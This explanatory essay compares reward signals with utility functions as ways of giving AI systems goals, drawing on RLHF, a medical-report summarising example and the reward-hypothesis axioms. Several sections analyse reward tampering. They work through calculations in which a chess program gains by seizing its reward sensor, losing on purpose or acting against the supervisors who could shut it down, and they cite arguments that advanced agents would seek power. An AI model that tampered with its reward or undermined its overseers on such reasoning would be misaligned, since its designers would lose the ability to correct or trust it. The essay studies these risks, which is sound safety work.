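# Giving AI systems goals through reward signals instead of explicit utility functions

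## Two ways to give a learning system a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do by acting and receiving a numerical score, the reward, for the results. Engineers have used it to build game-playing programs, control robots and train chatbots such as ChatGPT. The designer gives the system its goal through these scores, and the system finds out by trial and error which behaviour raises them.

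The other way is for the designer to write the goal down as a utility function, a rule that gives every state of the world a number for how good it is. The designer then builds a system that picks the actions most likely to lead to states with high numbers. Both ways give the system a number to maximise, but they differ in who works out the number and from what information. For some tasks, that difference determines whether the designer can state the goal at all.

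### The loop of action, observation and reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the basic loop with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat observes the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 if it isn't. At first its choices are random and the temperature fluctuates. Over many rounds the choices that led to reward become more frequent, until the thermostat has learned to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, without anyone programming that rule.

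The rule the thermostat ends up with is its *policy*, the way it chooses actions based on what it has observed. A policy can be a fixed rule ("below 70, heater on") or a set of probabilities, one for each possible action.

A heater takes time to warm a room, so a policy that looked only at the next reward would do badly. What the system learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the return from that step on is

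$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a feel for the size of the effect: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84, which is a mild push towards getting things done sooner. With $\gamma = 0$ the system ignores everything but the immediate reward.

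The *value* of a situation is the return that the system can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. A room at 66°F earns the thermostat nothing right now. Its value may still be high, because a sensible policy will soon bring the room into the rewarded range. (The word causes trouble. As Lambert points out, "value" in this technical sense has nothing to do with moral values, though papers on training chatbots use both senses, often without saying which.)

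### Who works out the number

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) use chess to compare the two kinds of system. A designer could give a chess program a utility function that assigns 1 to every board position in which the program has won and −1 to every position in which it has lost. The program would apply the function itself to the board as it understands it. Instead of supplying a function, the designer could have a judge watch the games and send the program a reward of 1 after each win and −1 after each loss. The evaluation then happens outside the program, which receives only the result.

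Their definitions make the difference exact. Write $B(s \mid a)$ for the probability, by the system's own estimate, that action $a$ leads to state $s$. A system with utility function $u$ picks the action with the highest

$V_u(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a)\, u(s)$

while a system that maximises reward picks the action with the highest

$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \left[ \sum_r r \cdot B(r \mid s) \right]$

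where $B(r \mid s)$ is the estimated probability of receiving reward $r$ in state $s$. If the reward received in each state always equals the utility of that state, the two sums are equal and the two systems choose alike. All the difference sits in the factor $B(r \mid s)$, the step from what happened to the score that arrives.

An example with invented numbers illustrates what that step can do. Suppose a move leads to a win with probability 0.7 and to a loss with probability 0.3, so its expected utility is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the judge wrongly records one loss in ten as a win, the expected reward of the same move is 0.46, and the extra 0.06 comes from lost games. A faulty sensor could cause the same kind of error. A sufficiently capable program could also alter the sensor so that it reports a win every time, which is the danger Everitt and Hutter had in mind.

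The terminology hides some of the difference between reward signals and utility functions. Murphy describes maximising expected summed reward as an instance of the "maximum expected utility principle", which is mathematically correct. But the utility in that case is the utility of receiving rewards, whereas a utility function over states of the world assigns value to the state of the chess board itself, regardless of what score anyone sends.

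Three more terms are easy to confuse. The *reward signal* is the stream of numbers the system receives as it acts, such as 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 for the thermostat. The *reward function* is the rule that determines the number for each situation, here "1 within two degrees of 70, otherwise 0". A designer often writes this rule as code, but it need not be written down. If a person watches and presses a button, the rule is that person's judgement.

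A *reward model* is a network trained to predict how highly people would rate something, and its prediction serves as the reward. If nobody knows which temperature the people in the room like, the designer could repeatedly ask them whether the room was more comfortable an hour ago or now, train a network to predict their answers, and use that network to score the thermostat. Lambert describes replacing the environment's fixed reward with a reward model as one of the main changes that turn ordinary reinforcement learning into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT. The designer builds the reward model and can adjust it, which gives more control but also adds one more thing to get wrong.

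Distinguishing between the reward signal, the reward function and the reward model helps to identify the cause of a failure. A broken thermometer corrupts the signal. Typing 90 instead of 70 as the target temperature is an error in the function. A reward model trained only on the answers of people in thick jumpers will give high scores to temperatures that are too cold for everyone else, even though the thermometer works and the code is correct.

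### How reward changes a neural network

In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a description of the situation and puts out a probability for each possible action. In a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the whole reply, which the network produces one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training repeats a short cycle: the network produces a reply, something scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters a little. Lambert reduces the adjustment to one line:

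$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$

The $\nabla_\theta$ term is the direction in which shifting the parameters $\theta$ makes action $a$ more likely in situation $s$. The factor $\Psi$ measures how good the action turned out to be. The algorithm makes the action more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In practice $\Psi$ is usually the reward minus some baseline, such as the average reward of a batch. Say the network writes four replies to the same prompt and they score 2, 5, 3 and 6. The average is 4, so the adjustments have weights of −2, +1, −1 and +2. The reply that scored 3 becomes less likely even though its reward was positive, because it is below the average. A chatbot that gives single replies gets one score for each, so the return is just that score.

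The formula doesn't state the goal. The score comes from outside the network and adjusts its parameters, leaving only a changed tendency to behave in certain ways. The network is scored only on replies it produces, so an excellent reply it never tries gets no reward. That is a good reason to start from a language model that has already learned to write. In the simpler algorithms, one score covers the entire reply. If a reply with nine good sentences and one false sentence scores above average, the update makes the false sentence more likely along with the rest.

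### An assistant that summarises medical reports

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that turns medical reports into summaries for patients. Patients can increasingly read their scan results online, but doctors write these reports for other doctors. Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, cite American research that found radiology reports were written at a 13th-grade reading level, while the average adult reads at an 8th-grade level. Researchers are already testing language models on this task. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, reviewed 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports.

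What would the assistant's utility function be? The hospital wants patients to come away with a clear and complete picture of their results, and without a needless fright. A first attempt might give each of these a score from 0 to 1 and add them up:

$U = 4 \times \text{clear} + 4 \times \text{complete} - 2 \times \text{alarming}$

Standard readability formulas are one way to measure clarity. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, for example, calculates a school grade from sentence length and the number of syllables per word. Language models do well by this measure. Alabed and colleagues found that simplification lowered the grade of CT reports by 6.2 on average and of X-ray reports by about 5. But deleting "not" from "The lump is not cancer" changes the grade by only 0.2, while leading the patient to believe the opposite of the truth. Short words and sentences are a sign of clarity, but they are also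 not quite what patients go by. When Magni and colleagues had patients choose between a radiologist's text and an AI version, the odds of choosing the AI version were 1.87 times as high when its comprehensibility was rated 4 out of 5 as when it was rated 1. How simple patients found the AI version made no detectable difference.

A function that scored a summary as "clear" when patients felt they understood it would probably give full marks to some summaries that radiologists would mark down. In the survey study *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, patients were confident that they understood the original report in 26% of responses and the summary in 98%. Yet radiologists judged that only 83% of the summaries represented the findings "extremely" or "very" well.

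"Complete" is no easier to define. The most complete summary is the original report, which the patient couldn't read, so the function has to count only what matters for that patient. Scans turn up minor findings of no relevance, and Alabed and colleagues note that explaining these can take up an appointment meant for more pressing problems. The same small cyst may be irrelevant for one patient but worth mentioning to another with a different medical history. To write this part of the function, the designer would need a rule for medical relevance.

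Simply minimizing how "alarming" the summary is would be harmful, because the least alarming way to report a cancer is to leave it out. Human authors are also tempted to soften bad news. Alabed and colleagues describe the worry that a radiologist who knows the patient will read the report might hint at cancer by recommending referral to a specialist meeting, without using the word. The hospital wants a summary no more alarming than the finding warrants, so the function must also specify how much alarm each finding warrants.

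The weights (4, 4 and 2) were guesses, and the formula doesn't yet account for mistakes. In the review by Alabed and colleagues, 7.2% of simplified reports contained an error and 0.9% contained a clinically significant one, though the second figure rests on only two studies. Every fix to the formula adds a new term to define. A penalty for errors, for example, would need a severity scale to separate clinically significant errors from the rest, and someone would have to decide how much clarity is worth one error of each grade.

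Even with a finished formula, the designer would face a problem that Everitt and Hutter raise for utility functions in general. The system evaluates the function itself, so the designer must express it in terms of the system's internal picture of the world. In a neural network, that picture is a mass of numbers that designers cannot easily read, and no one can point to the number that stands for "the patient has understood".

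A good utility function for the assistant may still exist, and writing one for chess is trivial. But a team could work on the assistant's utility function for a long time without being sure it had finished.

Now for a different task. A report describes a 6 mm nodule in the left breast, probably benign, with a follow-up scan due in six months. Here are two summaries of it:

- "The scan found a small lump, about 6 mm across, in your left breast. It is very probably harmless. Please come back for another scan in six months so that we can check that it has not changed."
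- "A BI-RADS 3 hypoechoic nodule is present. Malignancy cannot be excluded. Follow-up advised."

Most people will prefer the first summary within seconds, without a definition of clarity, a rule for relevance or a set of weights. They may not be able to write a good summary themselves. Lambert says a core intuition behind human feedback is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. In this case, it is also far easier than writing the rule for telling them apart.

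Patients make such judgements readily. Magni and colleagues put up posters in the waiting areas of two Milan hospitals and gave a questionnaire to anyone who asked for it. The questionnaire contained unlabelled pairs of texts, one by a radiologist and one by ChatGPT. The 314 respondents made 2,965 choices and preferred the ChatGPT version 63.3% of the time. A hospital could turn choices like these into scores and train its assistant on them without completing the formula.

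The choices were far from unanimous, though, and the result can depend on which question is asked. The same researchers also showed the texts to 20 physicians, who knew which was which. The physicians preferred the radiologist's version in 74% of their evaluations, but in 81% they judged the AI version better for patients. Either answer could be used as a score, and an assistant trained on the first would learn to write for doctors. The assistant would receive only the scores, and because many different goals could produce the same scores, they might not convey the intended one.

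## The case for using reward, and what it assumes

A well-known argument for giving goals through reward came out of work on measuring machine intelligence. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) wanted a test that would work on any machine, whatever its senses or hardware. They condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one of their own, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A test based on that definition has to give the same machine many different goals, so they needed a way to tell the machine what each goal was.

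### One channel for every goal

In this framework, an agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back perceptions. This exchange alone doesn't give the agent a goal. The designer could build one into the agent, but the agent would then have only that goal, so a test with a hundred tasks would need a hundred agents.

The obvious alternative to reward is to explain the goal in words, as people do with each other. This requires an agent with a good command of language, which Legg and Hutter thought was too much to assume in general. They add that explanation fails even with dogs and cats, which are fairly intelligent. Their objection was fair in 2006, but language models can now follow instructions, so people are using written goals again.

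Dogs can be trained with treats. Legg and Hutter apply the same idea to artificial agents by adding one more channel from the environment to the agent, with "the simplest possible semantics": a number, called the reward, that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, which it can do without understanding language or knowing what the designer has in mind.

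Legg and Hutter accept that every agent in their framework has the same built-in goal of getting reward, but only in a narrow sense. The designer can still set a new task by changing what earns reward, without modifying the agent. A dog may work only for treats, but its owner can get it to sit, fetch or find a lost glove by choosing what earns one. One of Legg and Hutter's examples pairs what the agent feels with a reward: 0 for cold, 1 for warm, 0.3 for hot and 0 for roasting. Moving the 1 from warm to cold would turn the same learner from a heating controller into a refrigeration controller. A hospital could likewise train one system to write for patients or for family doctors by changing who gives the scores.

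The goal "collect as much reward as you can" is slightly ambiguous because it doesn't specify a time period. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent picks 0 or 1 in every round and receives that number as its reward. The best policy is to pick 1 every time, but how two worse agents rank can depend on the time period. One agent picks at random throughout. The other picks 0 for the first 100 rounds, then 1 until round 5,000, and at random after that. After 100 rounds, the random agent has an expected total of 50 and the other has 0. After 5,000 rounds, the totals are 2,500 and 4,900. From then on both earn the same on average, so someone who cares only about the long run would call them equal.

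A discount factor would settle which agent did better, but someone has to choose it, and Legg and Hutter didn't want their test to depend on that choice. Instead, they require that the total reward from any environment never exceed 1. Whoever designs the rewards then has to build any preference for sooner over later into the rewards themselves.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. The same is true in the classical theory of utility, where a designer could double every utility and add 3 without changing which choices rank highest. Abel and Ho treat the numbers as syntax, like words on a page, whose meaning lies in the preferences they represent, such as a preference for one way of behaving over another. A reward signal is therefore simple mainly for the agent that receives it, since someone must first have preferences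 definite enough to turn into numbers.

### Who hands out the reward

Legg and Hutter treat reward as something the environment sends, but admit that this isn't quite accurate. A universe doesn't contain rewards for those who live in it, so something has to interpret the state of the world as good or bad. In humans that interpreter is built in, which is why touching a hot stove feels bad.

Legg and Hutter point out that if the reward were inside the agent and the agent had complete control over it, the agent could give itself the maximum all the time, and the framework would become meaningless. They conclude that the most accurate picture has three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the environment and rewards the agent. For their test, they put the goal system back into the environment.

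That shortcut is harmless in a mathematical test, where the author can stipulate how the rewards arise. For an assistant in a hospital, the goal system consists of raters, a database of their scores and the software that passes the scores on. These are all part of the assistant's environment, so a capable enough assistant could affect any of them.

### What reward spares the designer

Ten years later, Everitt and Hutter compared reward with the alternatives from the designer's point of view. A utility function for a vague task, such as making humans happy, is hard to write, and the designer also has to fit it to the agent's model of the world, which they may not be able to interpret. Reward avoids both problems because an evaluator looks at the result from the outside and gives reward in proportion to how satisfying it is.

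Everitt and Hutter then rate several designs on how easy they are to control, what the designer has to specify, and whether they avoid *reward tampering*. Reward tampering, which they call by its older name, wireheading, means interfering with how reward is produced or delivered in order to get more of it. A reward maximiser is easy to control and needs no specification, but it is prone to tampering. An agent with a utility function avoids tampering but is hard to control, because someone has to write the function.

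They also consider *value learners*, which try to maximise a utility function that they don't know at the start and have to work out from evidence. How easy these are to control and whether they tamper depend on the details. The designer has to specify how observations bear on which utility function is right. Everitt and Hutter's own proposal is a value learner with a restriction on its actions. They rate it as easy to control and free of the incentive to tamper, but it requires the designer to specify which utility functions the agent initially considers likely. They leave how to do that robustly as an open problem.

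The comparison slightly overstates the case for reward. The code contains no specification, but the hospital still has to choose raters, decide what to show them and word the question, and in Milan the physicians' verdict depended on the question they were asked.

### When the agent can reach the sensor

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) takes the narrow goal literally and argues that, in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. People don't have that goal, so very capable agents of this kind will often work against them. Legg and Hutter would agree about what the agent maximises. The disagreement is over whether maximising reward also achieves the broad goal. That depends on what else the agent can do to get reward, just as treats work well for training a dog if it can't get them out of the cupboard itself.

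If a chess program gets a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and has a 60% chance of winning its next game, its expected reward from playing is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it seizes the sensor that reports the result and fixes it at +1, its reward is 1. A program that maximises reward will therefore seize the sensor if it can.

A program with a utility function over board positions gets a different answer from the same calculation, because seizing the sensor doesn't move any pieces. The chance of reaching a won position is still 60%, so the plan is still worth 0.2, and any effort put into the sensor is taken away from playing the game.

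One might hope that the risk of failure would keep the reward maximiser honest. Suppose an attempt to seize the sensor succeeds with probability $p$, and a failed attempt costs the program the game. The attempt is worth

$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$

which beats 0.2 only when $p$ is above 0.6. In a single game, then, the program gains by tampering only if it is better at tampering than at chess. But a seized sensor stays seized. With a discount factor of 0.99, playing honestly for ever has a return of 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20, and a sensor fixed at +1 has a return of 100. If a failed attempt costs one game and honest play resumes afterwards, a 2% chance of success is already enough to make the attempt worthwhile. If the designers would catch a failed attempt and shut the program down for good, the chance has to be about 21%. Supervision does help, but it also gives the program a reason to deal with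 the supervisors.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne make the general case in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Their argument depends on what an agent can infer about the source of its reward. Every reward a chess program has received fits two explanations. The reward could depend on the judge's verdict, or on whatever number arrives at the input. Both explanations predict the same rewards as long as nobody interferes. An agent that is good at forming hypotheses will think of both, and it has a reason to test which is right, because if reward depends on the input, controlling the input would provide a far more reliable supply. It would then also have a reason to protect that supply from anyone who might restore the original arrangement. Writing for a general audience in The Decoder, they concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced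 reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

How much this matters depends on what the system can access and how well it plans. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that the simple scheme works for a moderately intelligent chess program, which tries to win. An agent that writes and runs code on the machine that grades it has many more ways to alter its scores than a summarising assistant that only produces text. The argument also concerns agents that deliberately maximise reward, and whether training produces such agents is a separate question.

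In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose a partial fix called current-RF (reward function) optimisation. The agent predicts where a plan would lead and scores that future with its current reward function. Suppose the chess program considers rewriting its reward function so that a loss counts as +1. Its current function still scores a loss as −1, so the program gains nothing from the rewrite.

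The program could still leave the function alone and feed it false information, such as a picture of a won board, and preventing that takes further design principles. The repair also needs a function that the agent can consult while planning, such as a trained reward model. If the reward comes from a judge who presses a button after the game, someone has to build that model first.

### Giving AIXI a utility function

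Much of this theory uses AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward maximiser that Hutter introduced in 2000. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, AIXI isn't given a description of its environment, so it assigns a probability to every environment that a computer program could describe and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all of them. Simpler environments get more weight, because an environment whose shortest description takes $K$ bits has weight $2^{-K}$, which halves with each extra bit. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers can use it to study what a reward maximiser would do with unlimited computing power.

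Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, cite the work by Cohen and colleagues as a reason to look beyond reward. They say AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward the creators chose. They therefore rebuild the model so that it can instead pursue a utility function, which assigns a number to each whole history of actions and observations. The environment no longer has to send rewards, and ordinary summed reward becomes a special case.

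Some utility functions have no best policy. For example, suppose an agent's utility is $1 - 1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9, and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which guarantees that a best policy exists. Continuity roughly means that a long enough beginning of a history almost determines its utility.

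The designer also has more to decide with an explicit utility function. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a certain point, and some researchers interpret this as a chance that the agent dies. Under that interpretation, the designer has to decide how much utility to assign to a life of any given length. With summed reward, the default is that the agent keeps the reward it has already received and gets no more after it dies.

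The extension shows that the mathematics of ideal agents doesn't require reward. But it helps less with tampering than one might expect, because the utility function applies to the agent's actions and observations. A doctored image can satisfy a function that assigns 1 to seeing a won chess position. To block that, the designer has to describe which observations are trustworthy, so the hospital would again have to complete an explicit formula. In a post about the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth doubts that a safe and useful function is easy to write down.

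### Reward as evidence

Value learning is meant to keep the convenience of reward without making reward the goal. Dewey defines a value learner as an agent that can learn and maximise any utility function, provided the designer specifies what counts as evidence about that function. The summarising assistant would then treat a high score from a patient as evidence of what patients need, rather than as something to maximise for its own sake.

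The explainer *Value learners and wireheading* argues that such an agent no longer has a reason to tamper, at least in the traditional sense, because its utility function changes by an abstract rule that connects histories to utility functions, and the agent can't physically alter that rule. But Everitt and Hutter show that a value learner which treats every reward it receives as reliable evidence assigns the same value to each action as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

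Their worked example is a chess program that can either reach a neutral result or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to the true utility function, which values a loss at −1, and 1/3 to a perverse one, which values a loss at +1. Both value the neutral result at 0. The program can also lose on purpose while fixing its reward sensor at +1. A reward of +1 after a loss is consistent only with the perverse function, so the program predicts that it will become certain of that function and value the loss at 1. Because this is higher than the value of the neutral result, the program loses on purpose, which makes an easier goal appear correct without improving the world.

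The two accounts differ over what the rule counts as evidence. A rule that ignores readings from a sensor the agent has tampered with would remove the incentive to tamper, but the designer of a neural network may be unable to tell which internal states correspond to a tampered sensor.

Everitt and Hutter's restriction gets round this by comparing two predictions. One is the reward that the agent expects to receive in a given state. The other is the reward it would expect there if its current beliefs about the utility function were its only guide. The agent may take only actions for which the two predictions match. The effect is that it can learn from evidence but can't choose an action because of the lesson it would produce. Their analogy is a fridge: deciding to look inside shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, though seeing the milk should. In the chess example, the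 program now has to judge a loss by its present beliefs, which gives

$\tfrac{2}{3} \times (-1) + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = -\tfrac{1}{3}$

and the neutral result wins.

The paper also includes a toy simulation with 20 states, some of which had a corrupted sensor. The reward maximiser always went to a state where the sensor showed the top score. Under most settings, the restricted learner could choose only states with an uncorrupted sensor. Both the proof and the simulation cover an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, not a system that acts for months.

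In a forum comment under the name paul dfr, De Font-Reaulx generalises the idea behind value learning by distinguishing two readings of the reward signal. On the *constitutive* reading, which he takes to be the textbook one, the agent optimises the signal itself. On the *evidential* reading, the signal is evidence about something else that the agent optimises. On this reading, standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the evidence is perfectly accurate and the agent believes that it is.

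*We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* makes the related claim that people learn about their own values from reward. For example, someone eats escamoles (ant larvae, a Mexican dish) for the first time, gets pleasant signals from their tongue and nose, and comes to believe that escamoles are good.

*Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk De Font-Reaulx gave in May 2026, compares reward with sight. Light on the retina helps a person judge how far away a tree is, but the judgement is about the tree. Likewise, he suggests, reward signals update the mind's estimates of value, but those estimates are not about the signals. An agent of this kind would have no use for a seized reward sensor, because it would disregard the manufactured +1 as it would a known optical illusion. The talk is mainly about natural minds, but its appendix has a result that applies to any learner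 of the right type.

The result concerns temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects an estimate of value whenever things turn out better or worse than expected. If the agent moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ and receives reward $r$, the error in its estimate is

$\delta = [r + V(s')] - V(s)$

and the method shifts $V(s)$ in the direction of $\delta$. A mouse that hears a sound and then finds cheese worth 1, having expected nothing, has an error of 1, and the sound becomes a promising one.

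De Font-Reaulx points out that if $r$ is replaced with a noisy signal of what really matters, the estimates still converge to the true values as long as the signal is unbiased. This means that in every situation, the signal's average equals the true quantity. The proof assumes a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each situation, which large neural networks don't do. If the signal is systematically misleading, the guarantee no longer holds. His example is an agent whose true goal is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar.

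Collecting more ratings reduces random error but not a bias that raters share. Suppose, for illustration, that an accurate summary deserves 7 out of 10 and a soothing one that leaves out the follow-up scan deserves 4. If individual raters are typically off by 2 points in either direction, the averages after 100 ratings of each summary will usually be within about 0.2 of 7 and 4, so the accurate one ranks higher. But raters who haven't seen the original report can't know that anything is missing, and they may give the soothing summary 4 extra points on average. Its average then settles at 8, and more ratings only make the assistant more confident in the wrong ranking.

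De Font-Reaulx also hopes that an agent unsure whether its signal is accurate will hesitate to do anything irreversible, because later evidence might show that it was pursuing the wrong thing. That seems right, but only if the agent suspects the particular fault. An agent that assumes raters' errors are random will grow more confident with every rating, including in the case of the missing scan. Someone has to specify for the agent how the signal can go wrong, and Everitt and Hutter list much the same specification as a requirement of value learning.

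### Scores in unfamiliar territory

A score can be accurate in every case anyone has checked and still mislead a system that finds something new. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that maximise a fixed score for outcomes, whether the score comes from handwritten code or from a network fitted to people's choices. Under the conditions they set out, random behaviour is safe. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. A very capable agent is dangerous because it can search a vast range of strategies and find outcomes that score highly but that nobody would want.

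They prove that a designer can rule this out only by supplying an enormous amount of information. The score can't reflect more about the designer's preferences than the data contains. A choice between two given texts carries at most one bit, so the 2,965 choices that Magni and colleagues collected in Milan carry at most 2,965 bits about what patients want, which is about 371 bytes, or a few lines of plain text.

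A reward model that starts from a language model has more evidence about what people like and fear, because the text it learned from is full of it. It is hard to say whether that is enough. Marklund and colleagues apply their result to all current methods of producing an objective, and they propose limiting the agent's capabilities. In their model, the right limit prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, so a hospital might get good summaries from an assistant that optimises its scores only moderately hard.

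### Five conditions

The case for reward is strong when a judge can recognise good results but nobody can write down what makes them good. The scores convey the intended goal only if five conditions hold.

1. Summed reward can express the goal. Legg and Hutter left open what earns reward, but whatever it is has to come out as numbers that add up over time. The "reward hypothesis" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton holds that all goals can take this form. A mark for each summary adds up easily. If the hospital also wants the assistant to treat patients alike, it is less obvious what mark any single summary should get.

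2. The score is right on average. Careless slips cancel out over many ratings. Mistakes that most raters share, such as overlooking an omission they have no means of noticing, do not.

3. The scores come from one consistent source. Legg and Hutter imagine a single goal system, and Everitt and Hutter a single judge with one utility function. A hospital that takes half its scores from physicians and half from patients may end up with an average that describes neither group.

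4. The score stays valid wherever the system goes. A seized sensor violates this condition, and so does a strange new style of summary that raters happen to love. Training makes such cases more likely, because it keeps moving the system towards whatever scores well.

5. The system comes to pursue what earns the score. AIXI maximises reward by definition, whereas training a network only adjusts its parameters. The essay *Two notions of a goal* separates the measure of success that an agent uses from the states of the world that its actions aim at. Raters may reward the assistant for summaries that patients understand, and it may learn to aim for short sentences and a friendly tone, which earned the same scores in training.

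## Checking that reward can express the goal

Before a hospital collects any ratings, it should check that some set of rewards could express what it wants. This check would be unnecessary if Sutton's reward hypothesis were true without exception, meaning that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounted to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time.

The reward hypothesis as stated is too loose to prove or refute, because it leaves open what counts as a goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) supplied the missing definitions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* and worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers.

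### What a goal must satisfy

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of whole histories of observations and actions. In an uncertain world, a policy can lead to different histories with different probabilities, so the ranking must also cover lotteries over histories, such as a 70% chance of a good month and a 30% chance of a bad one. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point onwards, its lottery always ranks at least as high as the other's.

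The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had already found four axioms that such a ranking must satisfy before a utility function can represent it:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who likes apples and bananas equally satisfies this. Someone who has no answer at all when weighing justice against mercy does not.
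- *Transitivity*: preferences don't run in circles. A person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice must prefer tea to juice. (Real raters sometimes break this axiom, which causes trouble when their choices become training data.)
- *Independence*: mixing the same alternative into both options changes nothing. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, however the coins are weighted.
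- *Continuity*: every option in the middle has a break-even point. If you prefer an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to you as a certain banana.

The break-even points determine the number for each outcome. If the apple counts as 1 and the chocolate as 0, and you would be equally happy with a banana or a gamble with a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, the banana counts as 0.7.

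These four axioms are already enough for a reward, provided it may depend on the whole history. The designer pays the agent the change in utility at each step:

$r_t = u(h_t) - u(h_{t-1})$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. Suppose a hospital values the month so far at 0 before the first summary, then at 3, 5 and 4 after each of three summaries. The rewards are 3, 2 and −1, and they add up to 4, the value of the whole month. Bowling and colleagues point out the catch: whoever computes this reward has to remember everything that has happened, which may be too much for any real agent or observer.

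Most reinforcement learning therefore uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. For a Markov reward to exist, preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step $t$ in front of two possible futures, $A$ and $B$. The gap between them may shrink, but only by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 that is the same for every pair of futures:

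$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$

A factor between 0 and 1 can represent an hour's wait that makes every dinner matter a little less. But if someone usually prefers curry to soup, except on days when they had curry for lunch, no such factor can represent the effect of lunch, because it would have to reverse the preference.

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward function $r$, with a discount that may vary from step to step, such that

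$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$

A history is worth the reward for its first step plus the discounted worth of the rest. This is the return from ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the discount can vary.

The theorem's converse also holds, so a designer who writes down a Markov reward has accepted all five axioms, perhaps without noticing. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions whether that is always appropriate. Its example is a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, which are hard to measure on one scale, though the completeness axiom requires the designer to prefer one or be indifferent between them. The hospital has the same difficulty comparing how clear and how complete the information is. If it uses reward, it doesn't have to write down weights for the two, but its scores will imply some.

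### When the goal belongs to the designer

The proof begins with goals that the agent can evaluate from its own observations, which Bowling and colleagues call *subjective* goals. The thermostat has a subjective goal because it measures the temperature and so could compute the reward itself.

The summarising assistant's goal is *objective*, meaning that it is held by a designer, here the hospital, with a separate stream of observations. The assistant sees only the medical report and its own text, while the hospital may learn later that a patient phoned in confusion or missed a follow-up scan. The theorem still holds if the designer's observations replace the agent's. If the hospital's ranking of what it observes satisfies the axioms, some reward expresses that ranking, and the hospital has to send that reward to the assistant.

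This helps when the designer sees more than the agent. But it also means the goal can't be more detailed than the designer's observations, so an omission the hospital never discovers can't count against a summary.

Experiments by psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky show that people often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it. That is a fair answer for a hospital board that has time to think its goals through, but it is less reassuring if the hospital plans to infer its goal from thousands of quick choices.

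### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give a small example of a goal that breaks the fifth axiom. The example has two states and two actions, and the designer accepts only policies that take a different action in each state.

In a concrete version of the example, a program assigns doctors to read scans. Every scan gets two readings, and the hospital wants a different doctor to do each one. Dr Adams and Dr Brown are available. The states are "first reading due" and "second reading due". Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ be the rewards for giving the first reading to Adams or Brown, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ the rewards for the second.

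| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, then Brown | $a_1 + b_2$ | Yes |
| Brown, then Adams | $b_1 + a_2$ | Yes |
| Adams twice | $a_1 + a_2$ | No |
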